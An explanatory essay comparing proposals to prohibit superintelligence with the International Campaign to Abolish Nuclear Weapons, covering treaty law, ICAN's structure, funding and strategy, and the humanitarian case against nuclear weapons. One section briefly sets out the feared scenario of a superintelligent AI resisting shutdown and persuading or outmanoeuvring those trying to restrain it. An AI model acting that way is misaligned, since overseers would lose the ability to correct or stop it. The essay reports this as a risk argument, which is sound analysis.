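# Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence and the lessons of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons

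## Weapons bans and the proposal to ban superintelligence

Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence want governments to outlaw building AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such AI yet, though several large companies are trying. Some campaigners look for a model in the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of organisations that started in 2007, helped to win a treaty against nuclear weapons in 2017 and received that year's Nobel Peace Prize. ICAN itself borrowed from older coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions. Together, these coalitions provide some thirty years of evidence about what happens when groups outside government try to ban weapons that powerful states want to keep.

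### The two demands

The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW) has already made the nuclear demand law for the states that accepted it. Article 1 commits each member "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. Members also may not use or threaten to use them, transfer or receive them, help others do any of this, or let another state station them on their territory. The ban has no end date, and no state may join with exceptions for itself. A member can leave, but it must declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests and then wait twelve months, or longer if it is at war at the end of that period.

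In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence with no legal force. Bloomberg Government reported it on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement, given in full in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". The institute has counted 134,015 signatures. Beatrice Fihn, who was ICAN's director when it received the Nobel prize, was one of the first to sign.

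The sentence does not specify who should enact the prohibition, who would certify the consensus, or how much public support counts as strong. Signatories also disagree on whether the proposal is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as a call for a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that the same institute sought in 2023.

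A pause halts development until certain conditions hold, whereas a prohibition makes development unlawful, with or without conditions for lifting the ban. The Statement calls for a prohibition with conditions, which is weaker than a commitment "never under any circumstances" to develop superintelligence. How much weaker depends on whether anyone could ever meet the conditions. Other campaigners stress urgency more than the conditions for lifting a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now and not wait for "another warning shot".

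### How a treaty binds a state

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes the steps by which a treaty becomes binding on a state. First, the negotiating states adopt a text, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. Adoption at an international conference requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some forums instead require consensus, so any participating state can block a decision.

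States then sign the treaty. For most large treaties, a signature only expresses willingness to continue the process, although a signatory must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The delay gives its government time to get approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can accede, which has the same legal effect as ratifying. Once the treaty is in force, a state that has ratified or acceded is a state party. A treaty can have many more signatories than parties. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* lists 95 signatories and 74 ratifications of the TPNW as of September 2025, so at least 21 signatories had not yet ratified it.

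Entry into force is the last step, and each treaty sets its own conditions for it. The TPNW required fifty ratifications or accessions, followed by a ninety-day wait. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the fiftieth came in October 2020 and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. Because the TPNW, unlike some treaties, did not require particular states to consent, the nuclear-armed states could not hold it up by refusing to join.

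States that stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) could ignore it. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980), a treaty creates obligations for an outside state only if that state expressly consents in writing. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 101 of the world's 197 states as parties or signatories as of November 2026. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, and neither is any of the 33 "umbrella" states, which have no nuclear weapons and rely on an ally's for their defence.

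The treaty's first review conference, which closed in New York on 4 December 2026, had the same limit, since no state with a nuclear deterrent had a vote. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). The declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026), a point that was easier to agree on without those states.

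The same rule would apply to a treaty on superintelligence, with the added complication that companies are building the technology, while treaties of this kind bind states. The TPNW covers private persons indirectly, through Article 5, which obliges each party to prevent and punish prohibited activity by anyone under its jurisdiction. An AI treaty on that model would restrict a company only through a government with authority over it. If that government did not join, the treaty would not cover the company's work there.

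### From landmines to nuclear weapons

The TPNW came out of a tradition called humanitarian disarmament. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman 2018), a summary of a conference at Harvard Law School, describes it as an effort to prevent and repair the human suffering that weapons cause, chiefly by building international norms. Norms are shared standards of what states may properly do, and they can affect conduct even without binding law. Advocates of humanitarian disarmament judge a weapon by what it does to people, regardless of its military usefulness, whereas older arms control focused on the security of states and on which weapons upset the balance between them. Nongovernmental groups drive the process, usually working with sympathetic states and the Red Cross.

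The approach dates from the landmine campaign of the 1990s. In 1994 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that a worldwide ban was the only truly effective solution from a humanitarian point of view, and a treaty followed three years later. The dates below come mostly from the timeline that Docherty and colleagues compiled.

| Weapon | Coalition formed | Treaty negotiations began | Treaty adopted | In force |
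|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel landmines | 1992 | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2007 | 2017 | 2017 | 2021 |

The first two coalitions each took about five years to get from founding to treaty, and ICAN took ten. Most of that decade passed before negotiations began. The negotiations took two sessions in 2017, which lasted about four weeks in total, according to dates from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

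Each of the treaties bans a whole class of weapon, requires members to destroy what they hold, and provides for victims and contaminated land. Fihn told the Harvard conference that ICAN had modelled its work largely on the landmine campaign. By then other groups had taken up the approach against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They sought a largely pre-emptive ban, one that governments adopt before anyone has built or widely used the technology. A ban on superintelligence would be entirely pre-emptive, because no one has built it yet.

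### What superintelligence is, and who is building it

The Statement and its press release define superintelligence differently. The Statement's preamble, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". In Hardin's press release, the phrase is "most cognitive tasks". An AI could meet the second definition years before the first, so a legislator would have to choose between them.

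*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of three properties at or above the level of the most capable humans: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth), and intelligence (competence at mental work). A chess program has intelligence in this sense, but not autonomy or generality. Superintelligence is at the far end of the same scale, where systems might run hundreds of times faster than people and rival the capabilities of whole companies or nations. Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute and argues for a ban, but the analysis does not depend on that position.

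Aguirre writes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with AGI as their specific goal, and that Meta and Microsoft now pursue much the same goal. These companies have a commercial motive, since whoever automates human labour can hope for a share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Governments have a motive too, because each fears that a rival might get a decisive military advantage first.

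Building these systems takes enormous computing resources. A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a list of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers choose a score for how well the network performs a task, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve that score, using huge amounts of data. Each adjustment requires arithmetic on the weights, so a larger network or more data requires more arithmetic and more of the specialised chips that do it. Developers keep paying for more computation because of "scaling laws", which are measured relationships between the computation used to train a model and its capability.

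Aguirre thinks governments could also use this need for computing power to address the problem. Only a handful of companies make the chips. A government could require reports on their use, impose hard caps on the computation used to train or run a model, and build limits into the hardware. This would also help parties to an agreement verify that others are keeping it. But current methods are what make AI dependent on so much computing power. If someone finds a way to reach the same capability with less computation, governments would have to lower the caps, and the less computation a method needs, the harder it is to monitor.

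### Why some people fear it and others do not

The fear of superintelligence starts with how AI systems are trained. Developers specify a score but do not write the method the network uses to reach it, and nobody can yet tell from the weights what the system will do in pursuit of a goal. If such a system had goals and could plan far better and faster than people, it would have a reason to improve itself, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. For similar reasons, it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

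The law would be of limited use once a superintelligence existed. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all presume a state able to compel obedience. A superintelligence might foresee attempts to restrain it, or persuade the people in charge not to make them. Chesterman calls this the control problem. He also discusses the alignment problem, which is whether the system's goals would stay consistent with human values. A system could cause disaster without malice. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ruins the world because it pursues that goal so effectively.

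Aguirre thinks much of the danger would remain even if developers solved alignment, because a few firms or states would then control overwhelmingly powerful AI systems, and their rivals might go to war to stop them from gaining that control.

Some of those who hold these fears run AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and Aguirre notes that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. His further claim that there is no controversy about the risk among those building the technology is too strong. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Aguirre wrote, had publicly dismissed the fear of extinction for years, arguing that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. The argument for loss of control depends on a series of inferences about a system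 nobody has observed, and people who find one of them weak can reasonably reject the conclusion. The signatures show that well-placed people take the argument seriously, which is a reason for others to look at it closely but does not show that it is correct.

Chesterman broadly accepts the danger but thinks a ban is the wrong response. In Chesterman's view, prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore. States that want the benefits of AI have reason to leave abstention to others. It is also hard to define legally, in computational terms, how closely a system must resemble a human mind to be prohibited. Chesterman acknowledges that red lines against human cloning and against biological and chemical weapons have worked, but prefers a middle course and describes proposals for licensing, transparency and an international oversight body modeled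 on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Aguirre's proposed caps on computing address part of this problem. A secret project would need more chips than it could easily hide, and a limit on the number of operations is easier to write into law than a standard based on resemblance to the mind. But the number of operations is only a proxy for the danger, and the caps by themselves don't constrain a powerful state that refuses to adopt them.

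### Did it work? Three different questions

People who disagree about whether the nuclear ban "worked" are often answering different questions. One is whether the campaign won its treaty, as the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all did. Membership figures also bear on this question, since they show how many governments accept the rule. Of the 101 states that have signed or joined the TPNW, none has nuclear weapons to give up.

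Whether the TPNW has changed anyone's conduct is a separate question. The Arms Control Association concedes that the treaty by itself will not eliminate any nuclear weapons, and expects it to work by making them less legitimate. Campaigners call this stigmatisation, which means making a weapon so discreditable that owning, financing or defending it has damaging consequences. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which supports the treaty, reports that the nuclear-armed states are still paying to modernise and expand their arsenals. Fihn said in 2018 that the treaty was already leading to stronger demands on banks to stop financing nuclear weapons producers, though such demands do not show that any bank has sold its shares. According to NTI, opponents worry that the TPNW could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most states regard as the foundation of nuclear restraint.

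The hardest thing to establish is whether a campaign caused the changes that followed it. Steve Goose, a co-founder of the landmine campaign, told the Harvard conference that states had destroyed 50 million stockpiled mines and that thirty countries had cleared all their land of mines. He put the lives and limbs saved at "tens of thousands, or hundreds of thousands", a wide range that shows how rough such estimates are. Even if the stockpile figure is exact, we could not tell from it how many of those mines armies would have scrapped anyway as obsolete, or whether governments would have written the treaty without the campaign. The states that join a ban first also tend to be those with least to lose by it, so members may have behaved well before they joined. Better evidence would come from comparing states' conduct before and after joining with that of similar states outside the ban, or from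 records in which officials explain why they changed policy.

A campaign might also fail to get a treaty and still frighten companies or their investors into slowing down. With superintelligence, a campaign's effect is also harder to establish, because success would mean that nobody builds it. If nobody has built it by 2040, a ban may have held, or superintelligence may have been harder to build than the companies thought.

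## How ICAN was organised

ICAN's partner organisations do most of its campaigning. At the end of 2025 it had 731 partners in 113 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A committee of about ten partners sets the strategy, and a small staff headquartered in Geneva coordinates the work.

### From Melbourne to Geneva

Ron McCoy, a retired obstetrician in Malaysia, proposed the campaign after a 2005 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made no progress on disarmament. He was co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors that had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Supporters in Melbourne raised the first money and opened an office there in 2006. They launched ICAN in Melbourne on 23 April 2007, and again a week later in Vienna, where the members of the NPT were meeting. Tilman Ruff, a public health physician at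 the University of Melbourne, was the founding chair. Norwegian money paid for offices in Oslo in 2010 and Geneva in 2011.

The coalition was still fairly modest in early 2013, when Inter Press Service's *Preparing to Fight Off Doomsday* put it at 286 organisations.

| Date | Partner organisations | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | 286 | 68 |
| Late 2017 | 468 | over 100 |
| November 2022 | 652 | 107 |
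| End of 2025 | 731 | 113 |

ICAN spread to most of its countries before it won the Nobel Peace Prize. Since then it has added more than 260 partners but only about a dozen countries, so most of the later growth came from countries where it already had partners. Some of these countries have dozens. ICAN Australia's *About ICAN* gives a figure of more than 75 for Australia, and ICAN Norway coordinates about 60.

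These totals count the organisations that endorse the campaign and are a poor measure of how much work anyone does, because joining is easy. Any non-governmental organisation may apply, and ICAN has advertised that it charges no joining fee or subscription. Many partners work mainly on other issues. In an interview with the political scientist Michal Onderco, Daniel Högsta, who joined ICAN as an intern in 2013 and later coordinated its campaigns, mentions a partner in Guatemala that protects people who have suffered sexual violence (Wilson Center, *Interview with Daniel Högsta*, 2022).

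### Who decides

*International Structure* (ICAN, 2025) lists four promises that a new partner makes. The partner must recognise the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and the urgent need to eliminate them; support the TPNW and promote wider membership of it; identify publicly with ICAN; and keep the staff informed of its plans and operate non-violently. It can decline any joint action and campaign for other goals that are consistent with ICAN's own. Groups that attack NATO can therefore belong alongside groups that never mention it, and Högsta says the staff do not try to mediate between such partners unless a quarrel gets in the way of the campaign.

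The international steering group, made up of eight to twelve partner organisations, is responsible for strategy, budgets and fundraising. It meets about every six weeks and supervises the executive director. Each member has one vote, whatever its size. The group tries to reach consensus, but a simple majority can decide if that fails. Members serve two-year terms and must step down for two years after six years in a row.

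A steering group of at most a dozen organisations controls ICAN's strategy and money. Every two years it calls for applicants and chooses its members from among them, without a vote by partners. Applicants need staff and resources to spare, which favours established groups. The steering group also decides which organisations may become partners, and it can expel any that do not respect ICAN's aims. But it has little power over what partners do in their own countries, since it cannot give them orders.

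The executive director and staff run the campaign from day to day. Beatrice Fihn held the post from 2014 until after the treaty took effect, and Melissa Parke holds it now. Few of the staff were weapons specialists when they joined. Högsta, who had studied law, says that newcomers get a crash course and that the policy and research director knows the technical side.

### Who pays

ICAN spent about 2.3 million Swiss francs in 2025, including 1.4 million on staff. It estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent more than $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, or about ICAN's yearly budget every quarter of an hour. ICAN's income is also unsteady. Its audited accounts show that grants fell from 3.6 million francs in 2023 to just under 2 million in 2024. Preliminary figures show a slight recovery to 2.2 million in 2025. In both 2024 and 2025, ICAN spent more than it received and covered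 the gap from its reserves.

ICAN's donors in 2025 included the governments of Austria, Malta and New Zealand, and the city and canton of Geneva. Private donors included the Ploughshares Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation based in Tokyo. ICAN lists its donors without amounts, so an outsider cannot tell from the list how far the campaign depends on any one of them. It identifies two donors only as a "private US foundation" and a "private Geneva-based foundation".

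ICAN once depended on the Norwegian government for nearly 90 per cent of its budget, according to Development Today's *How Norway crippled Nobel laureate ICAN by cutting vital funding* (2017). A new right-wing government in Oslo ended all of this aid around 2015, which brought ICAN close to collapse two years before it won the Nobel prize.

Högsta told the civil society network CIVICUS after the prize, in *All governments agree*, that governments and foundations like to fund research and meetings but that far fewer will fund advocacy. Högsta also doubted that campaigners who relied on the generosity of governments would get "the progressive outcomes we need". ICAN still takes government money, and Austria, one of its donors, was among the leading advocates of the treaty. This is less of a conflict than funding from a nuclear-armed state would be, but it still gives ICAN a reason to go easy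 on the governments that fund it.

### The choice of a single demand

ICAN began to concentrate on a treaty that simply banned nuclear weapons only in 2011, according to Högsta. Many abolitionists had for years wanted a nuclear weapons convention, a comprehensive agreement that would outlaw the weapons and also set out the stages for dismantling them, the inspections and the body in charge. In 2007, the year ICAN launched, Ruff co-edited a book for the physicians' federation called *Securing our Survival: The Case for a Nuclear Weapons Convention*.

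A convention needs the nuclear-armed states from the beginning. Only they can accept dates for scrapping their warheads and let inspectors watch, so any one of them can stall the project by staying away. But states without nuclear weapons could write a ban among themselves, bring it into force and leave it open for the others to join. In the CIVICUS interview, Högsta explains the strategy by saying that the nuclear-armed states and their allies were blocking progress, so waiting for them was "not an option".

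Disappointment also contributed to the timing. In 2009 President Obama endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and Högsta thinks the lack of follow-through convinced other governments that they would have to set the agenda themselves.

A ban was also easier for a loose coalition to agree on. Seth Shelden, ICAN's liaison at the United Nations, said in the Harvard International Review's *On Civil Society and the Fight Against Nuclear Weapons* that partners had different agendas and regional concerns but agreed on "one thing, at least", that there should be a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. People could join without knowing how to verify that a warhead had been dismantled. ICAN's staff often reduced the matter to whether nuclear weapons are good or bad. Högsta admits that this annoys people steeped in deterrence theory, but says it helps draw others in.

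It is hard to say how far ICAN made this choice independently, because Norway's government, its main funder, had the same idea. In February 2010 the Norwegian foreign minister said that experience with landmines and cluster munitions should guide how governments negotiate disarmament in general (Støre 2010, *Disarmament*). Egeland (2019), in *Oslo's "New Track"*, used interviews and internal ministry documents to show that a new treaty outlawing nuclear weapons was a key aim of that government from 2010. ICAN changed its focus a year later. Norway may have steered the campaign, or campaigners may have helped to persuade Norway, and both had recently watched the cluster munitions ban succeed. ICAN kept the same demand after the Norwegian funding stopped, which suggests that by then its commitment did not depend on the money.

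Supporters of a convention stayed in ICAN. In early 2013 Daisaku Ikeda, the president of Soka Gakkai International, proposed that campaigners and willing governments draft a convention. Global Issues' *‘Humanitarian Diplomacy’ Fights Nukes* (2013) reported that ICAN's project manager, Magnus Løvold, welcomed Ikeda's peace proposal. Soka Gakkai International is still an ICAN donor.

ICAN gave up a detailed plan for eliminating nuclear weapons. Under the TPNW, a nuclear-armed state can either destroy its arsenal and then join, or join first, take its weapons off operational status immediately and, within sixty days, submit a plan for destroying them. But the treaty leaves its parties to choose the "competent international authority" that would verify the destruction, and to set the deadlines. A convention would have specified much more. It would also have been negotiated with the nuclear-armed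 states, whereas ICAN had to rely on pressure to bring them in later. The sacrifice was large only if a convention was achievable, and there was little sign that it was, since no nuclear-armed state was close to accepting a date for giving up its last weapon.

### What national partners do

Much of ICAN's lobbying starts when a partner group reports that a debate or vote is coming in its own country, according to Högsta. Staff in Geneva then email the other partners in that country to find out who can do what, and the local group approaches the politicians because it has the contacts. Staff sometimes visit to help. Högsta and Fihn, for example, spoke at an event in the Belgian parliament that a partner had proposed and the Green party sponsored. One such lobbying effort aimed to get the Netherlands and Belgium, both NATO members, to observe the first meeting of TPNW members in 2022. Both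 countries sent observers, though neither has joined the treaty.

ICAN's onboarding guide advises new campaigners to keep several contacts in each government, because diplomats change jobs, and to keep anything embarrassing out of briefing notes, because people leave them in cafés. They should bring up farming with politicians from rural areas. The guide calls a poll showing what each party's voters think "a real game-changer". It suggests getting journalists to ring members of parliament with specific questions, since a call from the press worries politicians more than one from a campaigner.

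Partners can ask members of parliament to sign a pledge to work for their country to join the treaty, and ICAN counted 2,189 signatories in 27 countries at the end of 2025. The pledge does not bind a politician who later gains power. Anthony Albanese signed it before becoming prime minister of Australia in 2022. Australia then switched from voting against the annual UN resolution on the treaty to abstaining, but it has not joined the treaty. ICAN's Australian partners had also lobbied the Labor Party to commit to the treaty, and Högsta notes that some people now use wording in that commitment to qualify it.

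A parallel appeal to cities had 1,070 endorsements, including twelve capitals of NATO states. These totals are a poor guide to public opinion. In 2022 Germany had about 80 cities on the list and the Netherlands six or eight, by Onderco's count, and Högsta attributed the difference to Dutch partners having other priorities. Ireland had none because its government had already joined the treaty, so partners didn't need the appeal. Eastern Europe also had none. ICAN had few partners there, and Högsta expected cities to share their governments' hostility to the treaty. Högsta considers it part of the appeal's value that it gives people in an ordinary town something they can accomplish.

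Where a government is already sympathetic, ICAN's work is closer to technical assistance. In 2025 it helped organise workshops for officials in Eswatini and Mozambique, with the Mozambique workshop covering the legal and administrative steps for ratifying. Its partners in Ghana held meetings to advance ratification, and Ghana joined the treaty that September. ICAN also works with diplomats in New York. During the treaty negotiations, Shelden says, campaigners spoke in the sessions and told states on the sidelines what particular provisions should contain, though the states had the final say.

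Survivors have a prominent part in ICAN's work. Högsta told CIVICUS that ICAN drew leadership from people directly affected by nuclear weapons, including the hibakusha (survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki) and survivors of nuclear tests. In Italy in 2025, the Hiroshima survivor Masashi Ieshima and campaigners briefed the parliament's foreign affairs committee. The Democratic Party later introduced a resolution calling for constructive engagement with the TPNW. ICAN presents this as a result of the visit, but an opposition party's resolution does not commit the government to anything.

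### The landmine and cluster munition models

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) had shown that existing organisations could keep their own identities and still campaign together for one treaty. By the time that treaty took effect in 1999, the ICBL had more than 1,400 member groups, nearly twice as many as ICAN has now. The ICBL's *Who we are* describes members that do human rights, development, refugee and medical work. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Who we are*, the coalition and the ICBL now share a governance board made up of member organisations. ICAN's steering group is also made up of member organisations.

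ICAN also copied the earlier campaigns' order of events and their willingness to proceed without the great powers. Ruff calls the order "stigmatise – prohibit – eliminate", so the treaty comes before the weapon's owners have agreed to give it up. Högsta says a book on the cluster munitions campaign by John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, showed ICAN's staff how campaigners had worked with others in the field.

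Högsta warned against simply copying old campaigns and pointed out an important difference between nuclear weapons and landmines or cluster munitions. Umbrella states are allies that rely on US nuclear weapons for protection, and no comparable group of states relied on an ally's landmines or cluster munitions. The United States can cite its duty to those allies as a reason to keep its arsenal, and the allies can cite the alliance as a reason to stay out of a ban.

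### Who chooses the causes

In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter examines why some problems become international campaigns while others, perhaps as serious, do not. Carpenter used surveys, focus groups with practitioners and an analysis of the links between organisations' websites, and concludes that a few central organisations largely decide. Their senior people consider how serious a problem is, but also who is raising it, which other groups it touches and how it fits with causes they already support. A proposal to ban infant male circumcision failed to win over these organisations. The effort to ban autonomous weapons gained much more attention once Human Rights Watch took it up.

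Experienced organisations try to choose causes that can win, so some of the causes they adopt might have done well anyway. Still, ICAN's history fits Carpenter's account, as it had connections that few new causes start with. A federation that had already won a Nobel prize founded it, and its steering group in 2024 included Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, and the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Both had worked on the cluster munitions campaign.

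ICAN has since become a central organisation itself, and some people resent this. Onderco relayed a complaint from a scholar who had written about nuclear disarmament groups ten years earlier and found that many of them no longer appeared on the speakers' lists at treaty meetings. The scholar said ICAN had "put a blanket on all of them" and left the rest out. Högsta denied this, saying that plenty of organisations disagree with ICAN's approach and that nobody forced them to work on the TPNW, which had simply become the most popular topic in the field. The lists alone cannot show who is right, since a missing group might have started speaking through ICAN or run out of money.

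Onderco also suggested that partners with more staff must have more influence. Högsta did not see this happening, and argued that partners had little to fight over because they all wanted more signatures and ratifications. That is plausible for the wording of a leaflet but less convincing for strategy, which is up to a steering group that selects its own members.

Criticism of the narrow goal comes from two sides. Some academics who support the TPNW think the goal is too timid and want states to leave the NPT altogether. Högsta answers that no state would support ICAN if it took that position. Others prefer smaller steps, such as measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Högsta calls such work important and sees no conflict with it. But in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Ray Acheson* (2023), Acheson, who runs the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and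 Freedom, faults governments, academics and think tanks for settling for incremental reforms that keep the nuclear establishment going.

Högsta also conceded that the TPNW might not turn out to be the best tool, in which case campaigners would "try something else". That would be harder if groups with other ideas had closed or lost their specialists in the meantime, which is the best reason to take the complaint about ICAN's dominance seriously.

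## How the humanitarian argument was made

Governments that keep nuclear weapons justify them by deterrence, the idea that such destructive weapons help to keep the peace because nobody will attack a country that can answer with them. ICAN and its allies wanted governments to talk instead about what a nuclear explosion does to people, and whether anyone could help the survivors. In *The human cost of nuclear weapons* (2015), a special issue of the journal of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Elizabeth Minor, a researcher at the campaign group Article 36, calls this change of subject a deliberate strategy.

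### A phrase in the 2010 review text

In April 2010, a month before the NPT's five-yearly review, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva that the debate about nuclear weapons "must ultimately be about human beings" (Kellenberger, 2010, *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*). The ICRC had just reviewed what it and other agencies could do for the victims of a nuclear attack, and had found little international capacity and no realistic plan. Kellenberger also found it hard to see how any use of the weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. He asked states to negotiate a binding treaty to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons.

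The ICRC had long held this position. On 5 September 1945 it first said publicly that it wanted nuclear weapons banned, and in 1950 it asked governments for an agreement to ban them. But in 2010 some governments were ready to use the argument. Switzerland, with encouragement from the Red Cross, got the review conference to express "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". According to Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who later organised the Vienna conference, no NPT consensus document had explicitly addressed the subject since the treaty's preamble in 1968. *Tracing Notions about Catastrophic Humanitarian Consequences* (Caughley, 2023) examines the older origins of such wording.

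Potter (2017), who had taken part in NPT reviews for 27 years, calls this a "little-noticed phrase" that laid the foundation for the ban treaty. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) accepted the phrase, and Kmentt suspects that they saw it as a routine concession on wording. Because the five had agreed to it, the governments that took it up could say they were only carrying out the NPT.

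Those governments began in 2012 with a joint statement by sixteen states, which Switzerland read out at an NPT meeting. They repeated it with small changes over the next three years, and 159 states had joined by April 2015. Japan refused to sign until October 2013 because the statement said that nuclear weapons should never be used again "under any circumstances". South Africa, which coordinated the sponsors, would not delete the words but said that nobody should read them as a legal claim. Japan signed after a public debate at home. A few days after Japan's announcement, Australia presented a milder statement for American allies, warning that a ban alone would not eliminate the weapons. Seventeen states supported it.

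### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway, Mexico and Austria then each hosted a conference on the subject. The attendance figures below come from the chairs' summaries in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

| Conference | States attending | Official delegations from the five | Main additions to the evidence |
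|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | None | Medical care and disaster relief |
| Nayarit, February 2014 | 146 | None | Accidents and near misses; a full session for survivors |
| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | United States, Britain | Victims of nuclear tests; law and ethics |

Norway limited the Oslo meeting to expert presentations and drew no conclusions about what governments should do. ICAN held a forum over the preceding weekend, which drew 450 people from 70 countries, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, Oslo 2013* (2013).

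The five stayed away together, saying the meeting would divert attention from practical steps towards reductions. Kmentt thinks this was a mistake. The five seemed to assume that a discussion of nuclear weapons would achieve nothing if they were absent, but many other delegates took their absence as proof that the discussion was worth having. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, did attend.

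The Nayarit conference was more political. Nearly eighty delegations asked to speak. In a closing summary, the Mexican chair called the meeting "a point of no return" and proposed a diplomatic process towards a binding treaty. Mexico had written the summary on its own responsibility, and several allies of the United States complained that it left out their views. To keep these allies attending, Austria promised that the Vienna conference would not start negotiations and that its summary would cover both sides. Austria put its own conclusions into a separate national pledge, which other states could later join.

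The United States and Britain attended the Vienna conference. Kmentt attributes this partly to the crisis in Ukraine, which had given Washington less reason to show solidarity with Moscow. China sent a former diplomat who registered as an academic.

### The evidence

The simplest argument was that a nuclear explosion over a city kills doctors and wrecks hospitals just when huge numbers of people need them. Fritz Bilfinger, an ICRC delegate who reached Hiroshima three weeks after the bombing, telegraphed that the bomb had destroyed or badly damaged eighty per cent of the hospitals. He also reported that patients who seemed to be recovering suddenly relapsed and died. Radiation caused these deaths. It also endangers rescuers, so outside help arrives slowly or not at all. At Nayarit, the UN's disarmament research institute presented a study suggesting that the international relief system would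 cope poorly.

The three conference chairs stated the conclusion with different degrees of certainty. In Oslo, the Norwegian foreign minister thought it "unlikely" that any state or international body could respond adequately. The Mexican chair called it "a fact" that none could, and said that nobody could build the capacity even if they tried. Austria's chair returned to "unlikely" and added that preparation might still help, for example after terrorists set off a crude device. The Austrian version is the easiest to defend, because one small bomb in a rich country is a much smaller emergency than a nuclear war. ICAN preferred the stronger claim. Its co-chair, Akira Kawasaki, told the Oslo conference that no meaningful response was possible (Peace and Health Blog, *Nuclear preparedness*, 2013).

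Climate research made nuclear war relevant to countries far from any likely target. In 2012 the physicians' federation that had founded ICAN released Ira Helfand's study of how a limited nuclear war would affect the food supply. Helfand projected that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, lowering temperatures and shrinking harvests around the world. The second edition, released in 2013, was titled *Nuclear Famine: Two Billion People at Risk?* If Helfand is right, a war between two countries in Asia could starve people in Africa.

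Estimates of how many people would starve depend on models of smoke, weather and the food trade, which leave a lot of room for error. The chair of another conference in Vienna in 2022 acknowledged that researchers still lacked "an integrated full picture" of the effects. In 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to study them, with a report due in 2027. The UN's last broad study of this kind dates from 1988.

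At the 2014 Vienna conference, Matthew McKinzie gave Europeans a more local example. He simulated a 200-kiloton explosion at Aviano, an air base in northern Italy where the United States stores nuclear weapons. Based on past weather patterns, the simulation showed fallout spreading over large parts of Europe within days.

The conference in Nayarit, Mexico, also addressed how likely a nuclear explosion was. Most people who accept that one would be terrible also assume that it will not happen. The policy institute Chatham House presented a study of occasions when nuclear weapons had nearly gone off or been used. The journalist Eric Schlosser described an accident at a missile silo in Arkansas, and Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, explained the dangers of keeping missiles ready to fire at short notice. According to Kmentt, many delegates realised for the first time how often luck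 had prevented a disaster.

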